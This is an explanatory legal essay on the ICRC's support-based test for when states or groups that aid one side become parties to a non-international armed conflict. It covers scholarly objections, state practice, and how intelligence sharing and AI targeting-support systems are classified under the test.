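# The ICRC's support-based approach to co-belligerency and intelligence sharing

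## What it means to be a party to an armed conflict

The support-based approach is a legal test for deciding when a state, an international organisation or an armed group that helps one side of an existing armed conflict becomes a party to that conflict. Tristan Ferraro, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), set it out in *The applicability and application of international humanitarian law to multinational forces*, an article in the 2013 volume of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Ferraro was addressing the fairly narrow problem of peacekeeping and other multinational forces that help a government against rebels but do little of the shooting. The ICRC adopted the test and later widened it. It now also bears on intelligence sharing, because a partner that supplies a target's location may contribute a great deal to a strike without firing.

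Lawyers long called states that fight on the same side co-belligerents. In *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) prefer the newer word "co-party" and stress that it is not a separate status. A co-party is a party to the conflict with at least one other party on its side.

### The law and its interpreters

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and how they must treat prisoners, civilians and the wounded. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 and customary law supplement them. IHL applies once the facts amount to an armed conflict, even if nobody has declared a war or admits to being in one. The drafters of the 1949 Conventions preferred "armed conflict" to "war" because a government can always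 describe its attack as a police action or self-defence, and a factual term leaves less room for such arguments. The ICRC's 2024 opinion paper on how it classifies conflicts, *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?*, recounts this history.

No central authority decides whether an armed conflict exists. Each party has to work out which law governs its own operations. The ICRC makes an independent assessment, partly because states have tasked it with promoting understanding of IHL and partly because it needs the answer for its daily work. In a war between states, for instance, it has a right to visit prisoners of war and has to know which governments to approach. It normally tells the parties how it has classified the situation and usually makes this public. It also publishes Commentaries that explain the Conventions article by article. Military lawyers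 and courts take these seriously, but the ICRC's readings do not bind states.

### Two kinds of conflict

The definitions of armed conflict in use today come from one paragraph of a 1995 ruling by the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges needed a definition to decide defendant Duško Tadić's challenge to the tribunal's jurisdiction.

For an international armed conflict, the judges in Tadić required only a "resort to armed force between States". This threshold is very low, and Ferraro's examples of what meets it include a minor skirmish and the capture of one soldier. An attack is enough even if the victim never fires back. A strike by mistake is not enough, nor is the act of a soldier who exceeds orders. Selling or giving weapons to a state at war does not start a conflict with its enemy. Some lawyers would require more. A 2010 report of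 the International Law Association suggested that even fighting between states must reach some level of intensity.

The threshold is higher when an armed group is involved. The Tadić judges referred to "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups, and later courts derived two conditions from the phrase. First, the group must be sufficiently organised, which judges infer from such things as a command structure, disciplinary rules, control of territory and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire. No single indicator is essential. Second, the violence must be sufficiently intense, as shown by evidence such as the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians fleeing. The intensity threshold excludes riots and banditry, which several delegations at the 1949 conference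 had wanted to keep out of the Conventions. There is no minimum duration, but the ICRC considers it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would suffice.

A conflict that meets these conditions is a non-international armed conflict, even when foreign armies take part, so long as they fight only armed groups and the state whose territory they are on consents. Far fewer treaty rules apply to it than to an international one. The main one is Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions. According to the ICRC's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), this was the first time states agreed to regulate such conflicts in an international treaty. Customary law covers much of what the treaties leave out. In 2024 the ICRC counted more than 120 armed conflicts worldwide, of which around 100 were non-international, up from fewer than thirty in 2000.

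### What changes for a supporter that becomes a party

A party to an armed conflict must distinguish between civilians and fighters when it attacks, care for the wounded and treat detainees humanely. Some of these duties continue after a state stops being a party, such as its obligations to prisoners it still holds. Wentker and colleagues add that parties on the same side have duties concerning one another's conduct.

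For as long as a state is a party, its enemy may also attack members of its armed forces at any time, because of their membership and regardless of what they are doing. Even a soldier asleep in barracks is a lawful target. The exceptions are medical and religious personnel and anyone who is out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally attack a peacekeeping mission, but only while the mission's personnel have the protection IHL gives civilians. Ferraro points out that once the mission becomes a party to a non-international conflict, an ambush on it is no longer a war crime, although it remains a crime under domestic law.

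Direct participation in hostilities is a separate concept, though the similar terms are easily confused. It concerns individual civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If a shopkeeper guides gunmen towards an army patrol by telephone, the soldiers may fire on him during the call, but not a week later when he is back at work. His actions do not make his country a party to the conflict. By contrast, an army clerk whose state is a party is a lawful target all week, even if he has harmed no one. The legal position of a foreign soldier therefore depends heavily on whether his force as a whole is a party. If it is not, the enemy must treat him much as it would treat the shopkeeper.

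### Neutrality, lawful force, complicity and control

Public argument about whether a country is "at war" tends to run party status together with other legal questions that have their own tests.

The law of neutrality, partly codified in the Hague Conventions of 1907, bars states outside a war between other states from giving either side certain kinds of military help. Some scholars have argued that a neutral state that breaks these rules seriously enough becomes a party to the war, and American officials and courts borrowed the idea after 2001 to decide which armed groups counted as associates of Al-Qaeda. Wentker and colleagues reject this idea, and the historical record supports them. During the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait reportedly opened its airspace to Iraqi combat aircraft and gave Iraq money and logistical help, yet only Iran regarded it as a party. In 2003 Germany and Italy let the coalition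 that invaded Iraq use their territory, and they were not regarded as parties either. Treating every serious violator as a belligerent would also widen wars, which neutrality law is meant to contain.

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, and it forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. IHL applies whether or not the use of force is lawful under the Charter. A state that joins the defence of a victim of aggression may well become a party to the conflict, and the aggressor's troops then do not violate IHL merely by shooting at its soldiers. The aggressor still breaches the Charter by attacking that state, because there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. Becoming a party is therefore not unlawful in itself, and it does not entitle the other side to attack.

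A state's responsibility for helping another state break the law depends on what the recipient does with the help. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may be responsible for assistance that facilitates a wrongful act, even if it only ships arms from a great distance and is not a party to the conflict. Conversely, Droege and Tuck, two ICRC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, note in the first part of *Fighting together and international humanitarian law* (2017) that a state that becomes a party through its support is not necessarily responsible for its partners' conduct. Even a supporter that is not a party has some obligations. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* explains, the ICRC reads the Geneva Conventions as forbidding every state to contribute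 to violations by others.

The overall control test, set out in a later judgment in the Tadić case in 1999, is used to determine whether an armed group is a state's proxy. A state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and also coordinates its military activity or helps to plan it in general terms. The law then treats the group as an organ of that state rather than a separate party, and its fight against another government becomes an international armed conflict between the two states. Under the support-based approach, by contrast, the supporter and the side it supports are separate parties to the conflict.

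### The gap the ICRC saw

Suppose a government fighting rebels invites in a multinational force. The force's tankers refuel the government's jets on their way to bomb rebel positions, and its officers plan the raids with government officers. Rebels occasionally shoot at the force's convoys, but the two sides never exchange enough fire to count as intense violence.

The traditional method assesses each pair of opponents separately. The government and the rebels are plainly in a non-international armed conflict. The force and the rebels are not, because the violence between them falls below the threshold. The force therefore has no obligations as a party, and its personnel may claim protection from attack except, at most, while they individually take a direct part in a raid. The raids are killing rebels, who may lawfully shoot at the government's planners at any time but not at the foreign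 officers planning with them. Ferraro called this result illogical, and it is hard to disagree. The case was realistic, because the Security Council had expressly asked for support to government forces in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in Afghanistan, and in recent operations such support had often consisted of logistics, intelligence and planning.

Ferraro argued that a force supporting one side in a conflict between a government and rebels can become a party without being in a separate conflict of its own. The fighting between government and rebels already meets the intensity requirement, so the remaining question is whether the force's own acts form part of that fighting. Support that contributes directly to the collective conduct of hostilities makes the supporter a party to the existing conflict, but help that only builds up the recipient's capabilities does not. The traditional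 criteria still apply alongside this test. A mission becomes a party under them if its own fighting is intense enough, and Ferraro thought that repeated fire in self-defence could reach that threshold. The Special Court for Sierra Leone had been more protective in 2009, holding that peacekeepers who use force only to defend themselves keep their civilian protection. Ferraro objected that, on that view, a mission could become a party only by starting the fight.

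Other lawyers had wanted a higher threshold for UN troops than for anyone else. A Belgian military court held in 1997 that the UN force in Somalia would have become a party only through permanent, widespread and structured combat. Ferraro replied that nothing in IHL sets a special standard for peacekeepers and that no general practice of states supports one. According to de Soysa, in *The Applicability and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, participants in a 2014 London discussion of the article agreed that a Security Council mandate gives a force no exceptional status. However, Fortin (2026), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, finds it hard to tell whether state practice supports the support-based approach itself.

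### The texts in order

The dates on the covers are misleading, because both of Ferraro's articles appeared later than the volumes that contain them.

- **2014.** Ferraro's first article, in the volume for 2013, had its launch at a roundtable at Chatham House, the London policy institute, in November 2014. It dealt only with multinational forces.
- **2015.** The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) took up the application of IHL to multinational operations.
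- **2016.** The ICRC put the position into its updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention, at paragraphs 445 and 446, again with multinational forces in mind.
- **2016.** Ferraro (2015), in *The ICRC's legal position on the notion of armed conflict*, cites that Commentary and so came after it, despite the date of the volume. This second article covers any state, coalition or international organisation that intervenes in a non-international conflict. It leaves out support in wars between states, on the ground that the applicable law there is clear, an omission that looks larger since the invasion of Ukraine.
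- **2024.** The ICRC published its opinion paper online on 17 April. It names armed groups among the possible supporters and makes clear that the test is not confined to foreign intervention.
- **2025.** The updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention came out in October, after what Henckaerts (2025), in *Protecting civilians in good faith*, describes as five years of research and consultation. It restates the test at paragraphs 518 to 520. Fortin also draws attention to paragraph 525, where the ICRC accepts that a private company can be a party to a non-international armed conflict if it meets the same criteria as any other organised group.

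## The conditions of the ICRC's test and the objections to it

In his second article, Ferraro sets four conditions, and a supporter becomes a party to an existing conflict only if it meets all of them:

1. A non-international armed conflict is already under way in the territory where the supporter intervenes.
2. The supporter takes actions related to the conduct of hostilities in the context of that conflict.
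3. Its military operations support one of the parties to the conflict.
4. It acts under an official decision to support that party.

He had listed almost the same conditions for multinational forces in his first article. The ICRC explained the idea without a list in its 2016 Commentary, and in 2024 it dropped the requirement of an official decision for single states and armed groups.

### An existing conflict

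If there is no armed conflict yet, a supporter has none to join and can become a party only under the traditional criteria. Ferraro, in *The applicability and application of international humanitarian law to multinational forces*, called this condition self-explanatory. He included its reference to territory because most interventions take place where the conflict began. IHL still applies to the supporter's forces in international airspace, on the high seas, and in a neighbouring country if the fighting spills over. It is less clear whether a state that helps entirely from abroad "intervenes" in the territory.

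In 2024, the ICRC dealt separately with groups that start a campaign together when no conflict yet exists. If the groups coordinate closely enough, the ICRC adds up the violence between each of them and their opponent to see whether the total crosses the intensity threshold. It looks for coordination such as joint operations, simultaneous attacks and common rules of engagement, and does not consider a shared ideology or a common enemy enough.

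### A part in the hostilities

The test depends mainly on the requirement that the supporter's actions relate to the conduct of hostilities. Ferraro uses "hostilities" broadly to mean every act, violent or not, that is an integral part of an operation meant to destroy the enemy's military capacity or hamper its operations. The supporter's help can satisfy this requirement even if it harms the enemy only in combination with what the supported party does, provided that the help is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm.

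In its 2016 Commentary the ICRC likewise separates support with a direct impact on the enemy's operations from support that only builds capacity. Here is how the line falls for common kinds of support:

| Support | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the recipient's troops to the front line | Yes | It delivers them to the fighting |
| Refuelling jets that are taking part in air operations | Yes | The flights are part of the operation |
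| Planning and coordinating operations with the recipient | Yes | The planners help to shape particular attacks |
| Supplying ammunition to the front line | Yes | The link to the fighting is close |
| Delivering weapons for later use | No | The link to any eventual harm is too indirect |
| Training | No | It builds capacity |
| Money | No | It sustains the war effort in general |
| Political backing | No | It has no bearing on whether IHL applies |
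| Evacuating casualties only | No | It has no connection with the conduct of hostilities |

Most of these examples come from Ferraro's two articles. Front-line ammunition and casualty evacuation come from Chatham House's *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Multinational Forces* (2014), a summary of the London discussion of the first article. In *Some thoughts on the ICRC Support Based Approach*, Gill (2019) reads the test as excluding training, which follows from its exclusion of capacity-building. Intelligence that the recipient uses immediately also qualifies.

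Under the ICRC's test, whether support makes a state a party to the conflict depends on how close the support is to a particular operation, not on how much it helps. A year of arms deliveries may help a government far more than a dozen refuelling flights, but only the flights make the supplier a party.

Ferraro treats arms deliveries as indirect, but a footnote limits his causal argument to weapons that the recipient does not use immediately. The supplier's status may therefore depend on how soon the recipient uses them. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre (2019), in *The ICRC's 'support-based approach'*, object that this could penalise a supporter that meant to help only in a general way. They would look at the supporter's intent and infer it from the facts: how specific the help was, whether the supporter and recipient agreed on it when the recipient was already fighting, and what the supporter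 knew or could have known. This lets the supporter work out its position when it gives the help, but it is less useful to the enemy, who has to decide whom to attack and will rarely know what the supporter knew.

Paragraphs 445 and 446 of the 2016 Commentary are not fully consistent. In paragraph 445, the ICRC considers a multinational force at war in which some national contingents give support "short of involvement in the collective conduct of hostilities", and suggests that their states may become parties to the conflict depending on what the contingents do. In paragraph 446, it treats as decisive whether there is a contribution to the collective conduct of hostilities. Later versions follow paragraph 446.

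### Whether one act is enough

Ferraro left open whether a supporter has to help repeatedly. The question had hardly arisen in recent peace operations, because the forces involved had generally given support regularly and over long periods. He thought that repetition was generally the most important factor, but that one act could suffice if it was fundamental to the supported party's ability to carry out operations against its enemy. In a footnote, he wondered whether it would be wiser to wait for several acts before treating the force as a party, given the consequences of that status.

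This exception is awkward because a single gift of aircraft might well play a fundamental role in a government's capability to fight, yet the test excludes that kind of capacity-building. The exception makes sense only for an act that is already part of a specific operation, such as flying in the whole assault force for a decisive attack.

Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre think the main issue is the intensity of the support, whatever the number of acts. Because the consequences are so serious, they would require support that contributes substantially to undermining the enemy's military capabilities. They distinguish this from the intensity threshold for a new conflict, which a force that carries out no attacks may never come near. In 2024 the ICRC called for a "direct and effective contribution" to the hostilities, but did not settle how large or how frequent it must be.

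### Proving support when the outsider acts alone

Two states can attack the same armed group for separate reasons. Ferraro argues that a common goal does not prove that one is supporting the other, and that shared political views prove even less. In October 2001, for example, the United States attacked the Taliban, who were fighting the Northern Alliance, an Afghan armed coalition. Ferraro treats these as two unconnected conflicts at first, because American forces did not begin to support the Alliance until some months later.

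Proof is easy when the partners have set up a joint military structure, signed a cooperation agreement or received a Security Council mandate that lists support for the government among the force's tasks. Support need not be the force's main purpose, so long as the force is not acting solely for its own benefit. In doubtful cases, Ferraro would not treat the force as a party.

The test is difficult to apply to an outsider that coordinates with nobody. In his first article, Ferraro required it to be evident that the participants were pooling military resources against a common enemy. In the second, he accepted that support can also be "of a more unilateral nature". The question is then whether an observer could reasonably and objectively interpret the action as designed to help one party to the detriment of the other.

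Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre understandably find the combination confusing. They point to American strikes on Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen before 2017 and on Islamic State in Libya before August 2016. Both groups were already fighting the government of the country. The United States was not conducting joint operations with either government, so it is unclear whether it was supporting them. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre argue that a government's consent to the strikes, or its approval of them, does not show whether the strikes supported it. A formal request for help would be strong evidence of support, especially since states often make such requests in public. Armed groups seldom leave such clear evidence.

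In 2024 the ICRC moved back towards the first article. It now asks whether the operations objectively support a party, "in particular by effectively pooling and mobilizing its military resources with that party", and requires the pooling or coordination to be evident from what the supporter does. Read strictly, this test excludes a state that strikes entirely alone, though the words "in particular" leave some room for argument. If it does exclude such a state, only the traditional method can be applied to that state.

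### The official decision

Ferraro wanted evidence that the competent authorities had decided to help, so that a state or organisation would not become a party to the conflict because of a mistake or an officer who exceeded his powers. The state or organisation might still be responsible under international law for unauthorised conduct.

Since 2024 the ICRC has required an official decision only for international organisations and multinational forces, including coalitions of states. It gives the example of elements of a force that act outside the mandate. In practice, nobody has to find such a decision by a single state or an armed group any longer. Governments do not usually publish decisions to give covert help, and an armed group may keep no records.

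Ferraro regarded the four conditions together as proof of "belligerent intent", which he inferred from governments' conduct rather than their statements. The Chatham House summary illustrates this with Libya in 2011, although that was a war against a state. Some of the intervening states said they were only protecting civilians and had no belligerent intent, but they were carrying out air attacks on Libyan soldiers.

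The same summary describes a presumption for coalitions. Once NATO is a party to a conflict, the ICRC presumes that every state in the operation is also a party, unless it clearly operates differently from the rest, for instance by doing only medical work. An agreement that gives a contingent a "support role" on paper is not decisive.

### The missing legal basis

The ICRC accepts that no provision of IHL contains the test. According to Chatham House, the ICRC relies instead on the logic of IHL, the principle of distinction between combatants and civilians, and the equality of belligerents. Some participants in the London discussion were uneasy that the ICRC applied the ordinary rules to international conflicts but introduced new ones for non-international conflicts.

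The equality of belligerents means that IHL binds all parties in the same way, whoever was right to resort to force. The ICRC uses it to argue that a state cannot take part in a coalition that fights under the rules of IHL and also claim that its own soldiers are immune from attack. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre reply that the principle has nothing to do with who the parties are, and Gill agrees with them. They are right about this, because a rule that treats parties equally does not determine who has become a party. They also consider "the logic of IHL" too vague to support this extension of the law.

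Another possible basis is the older concept of co-belligerency, which is part of the law of neutrality and so applies only to wars between states. According to Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre, Ferraro told a 2018 conference in Bruges that the ICRC had used the word only as a description and was trying to stop using it. But in 2024 the ICRC still used the term "de facto co-belligerent".

The remaining argument is that it is absurd to class uniformed soldiers who plan air raids as civilians. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre agree that the label does not fit reality, though they concede that it is technically correct. An absurd result is a reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law has changed. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre suggest that the ICRC may, as it often does, be publishing a position in the hope that states will adopt it in their military manuals and legislation.

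Their own proposal is a test of "direct participation in a pre-existing NIAC" (non-international armed conflict). It takes over two elements of direct participation in hostilities. The act must directly undermine the enemy's military capabilities, and the supporter must carry it out to help one party to the detriment of another. Three things then change:

- The test applies to states, organisations and armed groups instead of individuals.
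- It covers acts that only a collective can perform, such as securing a perimeter.
- Party status begins once the participation reaches a certain intensity, which may take some repetition, and ends when there is no objective reason to expect more of it soon.

The proposal's rule on timing improves on the ICRC's conditions, which specify when a supporter becomes a party but not when it stops being one. However, the proposal's legal basis is not obviously firmer, because it extends direct participation, a concept made for individual civilians, to bring a whole state under the law of armed conflict. According to Chatham House, the ICRC developed its own factors because it thinks direct participation cannot apply to organised armed forces.

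In *Revisiting the Law on UN Peace Operations' Support to Partner Forces*, Mamiya and Vestner also find that the test lacks an appropriate legal basis. They would decide whether a non-international conflict exists from the totality of the circumstances, an approach they trace to the original spirit of common Article 3.

### Is the test needed, and whom does it expose?

Gill, a professor of military law at Amsterdam, rejects the test, partly because he thinks it would rarely apply. Armed groups seldom refuel aircraft or fly troops to the front. When one armed group helps another, it usually fights, and sustained fighting makes it a party under the traditional criteria. If a state sides with rebels against another government, the two states are in an international conflict and the test is irrelevant. The test would therefore matter mainly for international organisations whose support for a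 government goes beyond training but falls short of sustained combat.

Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre see a wider use for the approach. They cite Hezbollah, which supported the Syrian government against Islamic State and other groups, and the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, a Congolese armed group that supported the president of the Central African Republic against rebels. But both groups sent fighters, which somewhat strengthens Gill's argument.

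Gill thinks the traditional criteria are sufficient even for international organisations. He argues that the Yugoslav tribunal's indicators of intensity are illustrative, and that a sustained pattern of direct participation that significantly affects the parties' military capabilities could meet the threshold even if nobody in the force fires a weapon.

He then asks why the criteria for shooting to kill should be lower for someone who refuels an aircraft than for someone who was in the conflict from the start. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre give the best answer. The intensity threshold keeps the policing of riots outside IHL, and a government already in an armed conflict is past that point. It would be inconsistent to treat a partner in the same operations as if it were keeping public order. This is a good reason for IHL to govern the partner, but a weaker one for making its entire force a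 target after a small contribution. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre themselves want the contribution to be substantial.

Gill's most serious objection is that the test exposes the whole supporting force to attack at any time. Gill sees no gain for civilians to offset this, because applying IHL to a refuelling flight protects nobody on the ground.

Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre do see a gain for civilians from party status where the supporter itself carries out attacks. On the classical view, human rights treaties do not apply to an air strike abroad, because the attacking state lacks effective control there. If the state is not a party to the conflict, they argue, the law of armed conflict binds the pilot only through the rules on war crimes. Party status would add duties such as taking precautions to spare civilians, and would make the state answerable for breaches. Gill calls this mistaken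 because he holds that the targeting rules bind a state whenever its forces take a direct part in hostilities. At least for refuelling and planning, the gain for civilians looks small.

They also suggest that the exposure might deter foreign powers from intervening. Gill answers that deterring interventions is not the role of IHL, and that the ICRC would exceed its mandate by pursuing that aim.

The ICRC defends its test by arguing that the alternative is worse. Chatham House records that at some points most governments with troops in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan denied being parties to the conflict, on the ground that their soldiers fought only sporadically or not at all. If accepted, that position would have given troops who contributed significantly to the campaign the protection of civilians and none of the duties of a party.

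Gill's objections are also in tension with each other. If months of refuelling can satisfy the traditional criteria, then the refuellers are already lawful targets at any time, and the ICRC's approach newly exposes only those whose help is brief or occasional. The remaining dispute is over how much support makes the supporter a party to the conflict, and Gill has the stronger position on that question. Ferraro's refusal to rule out that a single act could be enough is the hardest part of the test to defend.

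Even for those who accept the test, it remains unsettled where IHL would apply. Gill fears that the test could extend IHL to the home territory of every state that contributes troops. The ICRC regards the law on that point as unsettled, though it sees cogent reasons for IHL to apply there alongside human rights law, which would normally take precedence.

The other question is which rules bind the new party. Common Article 3 binds every party to the conflict, but Additional Protocol II, the fuller treaty on non-international conflicts, binds only some. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre point out that the United States has not ratified it, so American forces could join a conflict alongside a government that has more treaty obligations than they do. Customary law narrows the difference, though lawyers still disagree about how much.

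### How states have responded

In 2019 Gill knew of no state that endorsed the test, and he called it no more than a policy position. He also thought international organisations implicitly rejected it in their doctrine for peace operations, and cited the 2017 *Leuven Manual* on the law that applies to such operations. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre, who view the test much more favourably, also found no conclusive state practice to support it.

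The state practice that comes closest to supporting the ICRC's test is the American doctrine of "associated forces", under which an armed group that joins Al-Qaeda's fight becomes a party to the conflict with the United States without any separate measure of intensity. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre consider this practice inconclusive because the doctrine does not define the necessary support precisely and may include very indirect help, which the ICRC excludes. Gill adds that the doctrine's purpose was to keep American operations within a 2001 authorisation under domestic law, so it is little evidence of what IHL requires. Fortin doubted in 2026 whether state practice supports the test, which suggests that the evidence had not become much clearer by then.

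## When sharing targeting intelligence meets the test

The ICRC's position on intelligence rests on a few phrases. In his second article, Ferraro lists "the provision of intelligence used immediately in the conduct of hostilities" among the kinds of support that can make a state a party, alongside carrying troops to the front and helping to plan operations. He reasons that each is part of a military operation that the supported party is carrying out, which makes it an "act of war".

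The ICRC's test still requires a direct contribution to the hostilities, although the ICRC used broader wording when it described the problem in 2024. It mentioned "intelligence activities for the benefit of one party over another" as something a supporter might do without ever fighting the enemy itself. On its own, that phrase would cover almost any intelligence partnership.

The change of wording could still matter, for example if a government receives the address of a rebel commander and waits three weeks for him to come home before it strikes. The strike depends on the information, but the government has not used it immediately. The 2024 wording has no time limit, so it covers this case more clearly than Ferraro's does.

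Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre read the test as excluding general intelligence that has no link to a specific attack. Most of what intelligence partners exchange probably falls between such general intelligence and a live target location.

### Four feeds from one partner

Suppose a government is fighting an armed group in a non-international armed conflict. A foreign state has posted intelligence officers to the government's capital under a public agreement to help defeat the group, and it sends the government four kinds of information. These facts satisfy the conditions requiring an existing conflict and support for one side, so only the link between the intelligence and the hostilities is in doubt.

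| What the state sends | Does it make the state a party? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A report on the group's finances | No | Follows from the exclusion of general intelligence and capacity-building |
| (b) Weekly maps of the group's positions | Usually not | Inference; the answer depends on how the government uses the maps |
| (c) Live coordinates that the government strikes within minutes | Yes, if the feed is sustained | Ferraro's wording covers the type of support; the amount needed is unsettled |
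| (d) A continuous AI-ranked list of targets from which the government's officers choose | Probably, once they regularly strike from it | Inference; the ICRC's conditions do not mention AI |

The finance report does not meet the test, even if it leads banks to freeze the group's accounts and fighters go unpaid. But if it gives the location of the house where the group keeps its cash, and the government bombs the house that night, that page was targeting intelligence, regardless of the report's title.

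The maps are harder to classify. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre contrast detailed information about specific individuals with "more general information about the enemy's location", and a weekly map seems to be the general kind. Sending fifty maps instead of one increases the amount of support without making it more direct. The classification changes if the government times its raids to each map's arrival, or if the foreign officers join their hosts in choosing which camp to raid. In the second case, the officers are helping to plan operations, which Ferraro counts as direct support in its own right.

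Sharing live coordinates is the clearest case of intelligence sharing that meets the test. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for individuals in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy. They accept that a civilian may be taking a direct part in hostilities by supplying exact coordinates as an integral part of a concrete operation, or by supplying information that is the main basis for an attack and clearly linked to it in time. That rule does not decide when a state becomes a party to a conflict, but Ferraro's causal reasoning is much the same.

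It remains open whether sharing one set of coordinates would meet the test, since Ferraro would not rule out that a single act could be enough. Given Gill's objection about exposure to attack, though, one set seems too little.

The ranked list can meet the test even though the government's officers choose what to strike. An officer also decides whether to fire on live coordinates, and that choice does not take the coordinates outside the test. Whether the list meets the test depends on how the officers use it. If they draw strikes from it as it updates, it works like a stream of live coordinates with advice about which to hit first. The advice arguably strengthens the case for party status, since ranking targets is close to planning. If the officers consult the list once a month to see which districts the group controls, it serves only as a map.

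Two of the assumptions in this example will often not hold in practice. A state can send all four feeds from its own territory, and it is unsettled whether such a state "intervenes" where the conflict is taking place. Intelligence partners also tend to work in secret, whereas the ICRC requires the pooling of resources or coordination to be evident from the supporter's actions, though it does not specify to whom. Party status depends on facts, not admissions, so secrecy presumably cannot prevent the test from being met, but it may leave the armed group unable to tell that it has a new enemy.

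### When the recipient decides what the information is for

Suppose the foreign state sends the government a map on Monday to help it route food convoys around the fighting, and on Tuesday the government's air force uses the map to bomb three camps. Under Ferraro's wording, the intelligence was "used immediately in the conduct of hostilities", and the foreign state may have moved towards party status because of a decision it took no part in.

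Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre objected to making the test depend on the recipient specifically with intelligence in mind, because the same information can serve one operation or the general war effort. Since the application of IHL cannot depend on a state of mind, they would infer the supplier's purpose from how detailed the information is, its timing, and what the supplier knew or could have known.

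Detail is the most useful of these in a single case. A named man's whereabouts at nine in the evening can help a force target him, but they aren't needed to route a food convoy.

Timing is weaker evidence. The example given is an agreement on support made when the recipient was already fighting, but the ICRC's test always presupposes an existing conflict, so most new agreements will be made at such a time. Timing is more informative when the arrangement predates the conflict. Two allies may have shared satellite images for twenty years before one of them faces a rebellion, and the sharing may continue without anyone having decided to help with the war. That explanation is no longer persuasive if the supplier learns of the air strikes and keeps sending the images.

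What the supplier could have known matters most in a long relationship. A state that sends a map to help protect food convoys may have no reason to expect the recipient to use it for bombing. But if the recipient does so four weeks in a row, the supplier can hardly describe the fifth map as help with food convoys. On this approach, two identical maps can have different legal effects because of what the supplier learned between sending them, which seems right. Information the supplier could have obtained also counts, so it gains nothing by not asking how its partner uses the material. A written condition that the recipient may use the maps only to protect convoys would be good evidence of purpose at first, but poor evidence once the recipient had openly ignored it.

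The approach is hard to apply in practice. Greipl and colleagues expect that, even in the exceptional cases where a civilian's information could amount to direct participation in hostilities, it will be difficult to establish whether a force needed or used it for targeting. This is also difficult to establish for a state's information, because air forces seldom publish the sources behind a strike. Even the state that supplied the information may not know, because the recipient may not tell it everything.

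### Supplying an AI system and supplying its output

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to the people who decide. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid these systems comparatively little attention. No separate body of law covers them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), the prevailing view among states is that existing international law governs military AI, whatever the technology.

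Philippa Webb's *Co-Party Status to Armed Conflict and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, explored how decision-support systems could disrupt Alexander Wentker's proposed criteria for identifying co-parties. In a reply on the same blog, *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, Wentker argued tentatively that general criteria can cover the new systems. He was defending his own test, but much of his reasoning also applies to the ICRC's, because both require a direct connection to the hostilities.

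Wentker's answer on supply depends on who operates the system. If the supporting state runs it and passes on targeting data as part of specific military operations, he sees no substantial difference from conventional intelligence sharing. If the state hands the system over and the recipient generates its own targets, the supporter has provided a military tool like any other, and only the recipient's use of it directly harms the enemy.

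This fits the ICRC's exclusion of ordinary arms deliveries and is a sensible starting point. In the example above, the ranked list counts because the foreign state produces it. If that state had instead given the government the software, trained its officers and left, it would probably not be a party to the conflict, even if the government killed the same people.

Ferraro's argument about arms deliveries does not cover weapons that the recipient uses immediately, so supplying a targeting model that the government installs and uses for strikes on the same day might meet the test. Under Wentker's distinction, the model would still count as a tool. The ICRC has not chosen between the two readings.

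Modern software also makes it hard to tell who the operator is. The model may run on servers in the supporting state while the recipient's officers type the queries, and the supporter's engineers may adjust it every night using data from the previous day's strikes. Wentker concedes that identifying the operator may not be simple, and compares the arguments over how far supplying states are involved in operating long-range weapons in Ukraine. A reasonable approach would be to ask what the supporter's staff do during an operation. If they select the data, check the results or keep the system working for a particular raid, they look like operators. Repairing faults and sending a new version every few months looks more like maintaining equipment.

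A state might supply raw data, such as a year of intercepted telephone records, from which the recipient's own model identifies a courier months later. The recipient acts on the model's output at once, but the state supplied only the underlying data. By analogy with general intelligence, this should not meet the test. Supplying live intercepts that the state knows are being used for that night's strikes is much closer to supplying live coordinates.

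### What automation does to knowledge, timing and coordination

Wentker describes Webb's deeper concern that these systems are increasingly likely to replace human judgement in practice, whatever the official procedures. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) raises a related concern that the way decision-support systems work challenges people's ability to exercise judgement in military decisions.

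Wentker replies that when officers merely carry out what a system has proposed, the decision is still theirs. The state whose forces deploy the system is responsible for the result, even if no person intervenes. His example is an automated defence that shoots down a hypersonic missile because nobody has time to react; everyone would still say that the state shot it down. This is convincing for the state that fires, but it does not settle the position of a partner whose system proposed the target. If the recipient's officers approve nearly every entry on the foreign state's list within seconds, the foreign state is in effect selecting the targets, and its role is hard to describe as background support.

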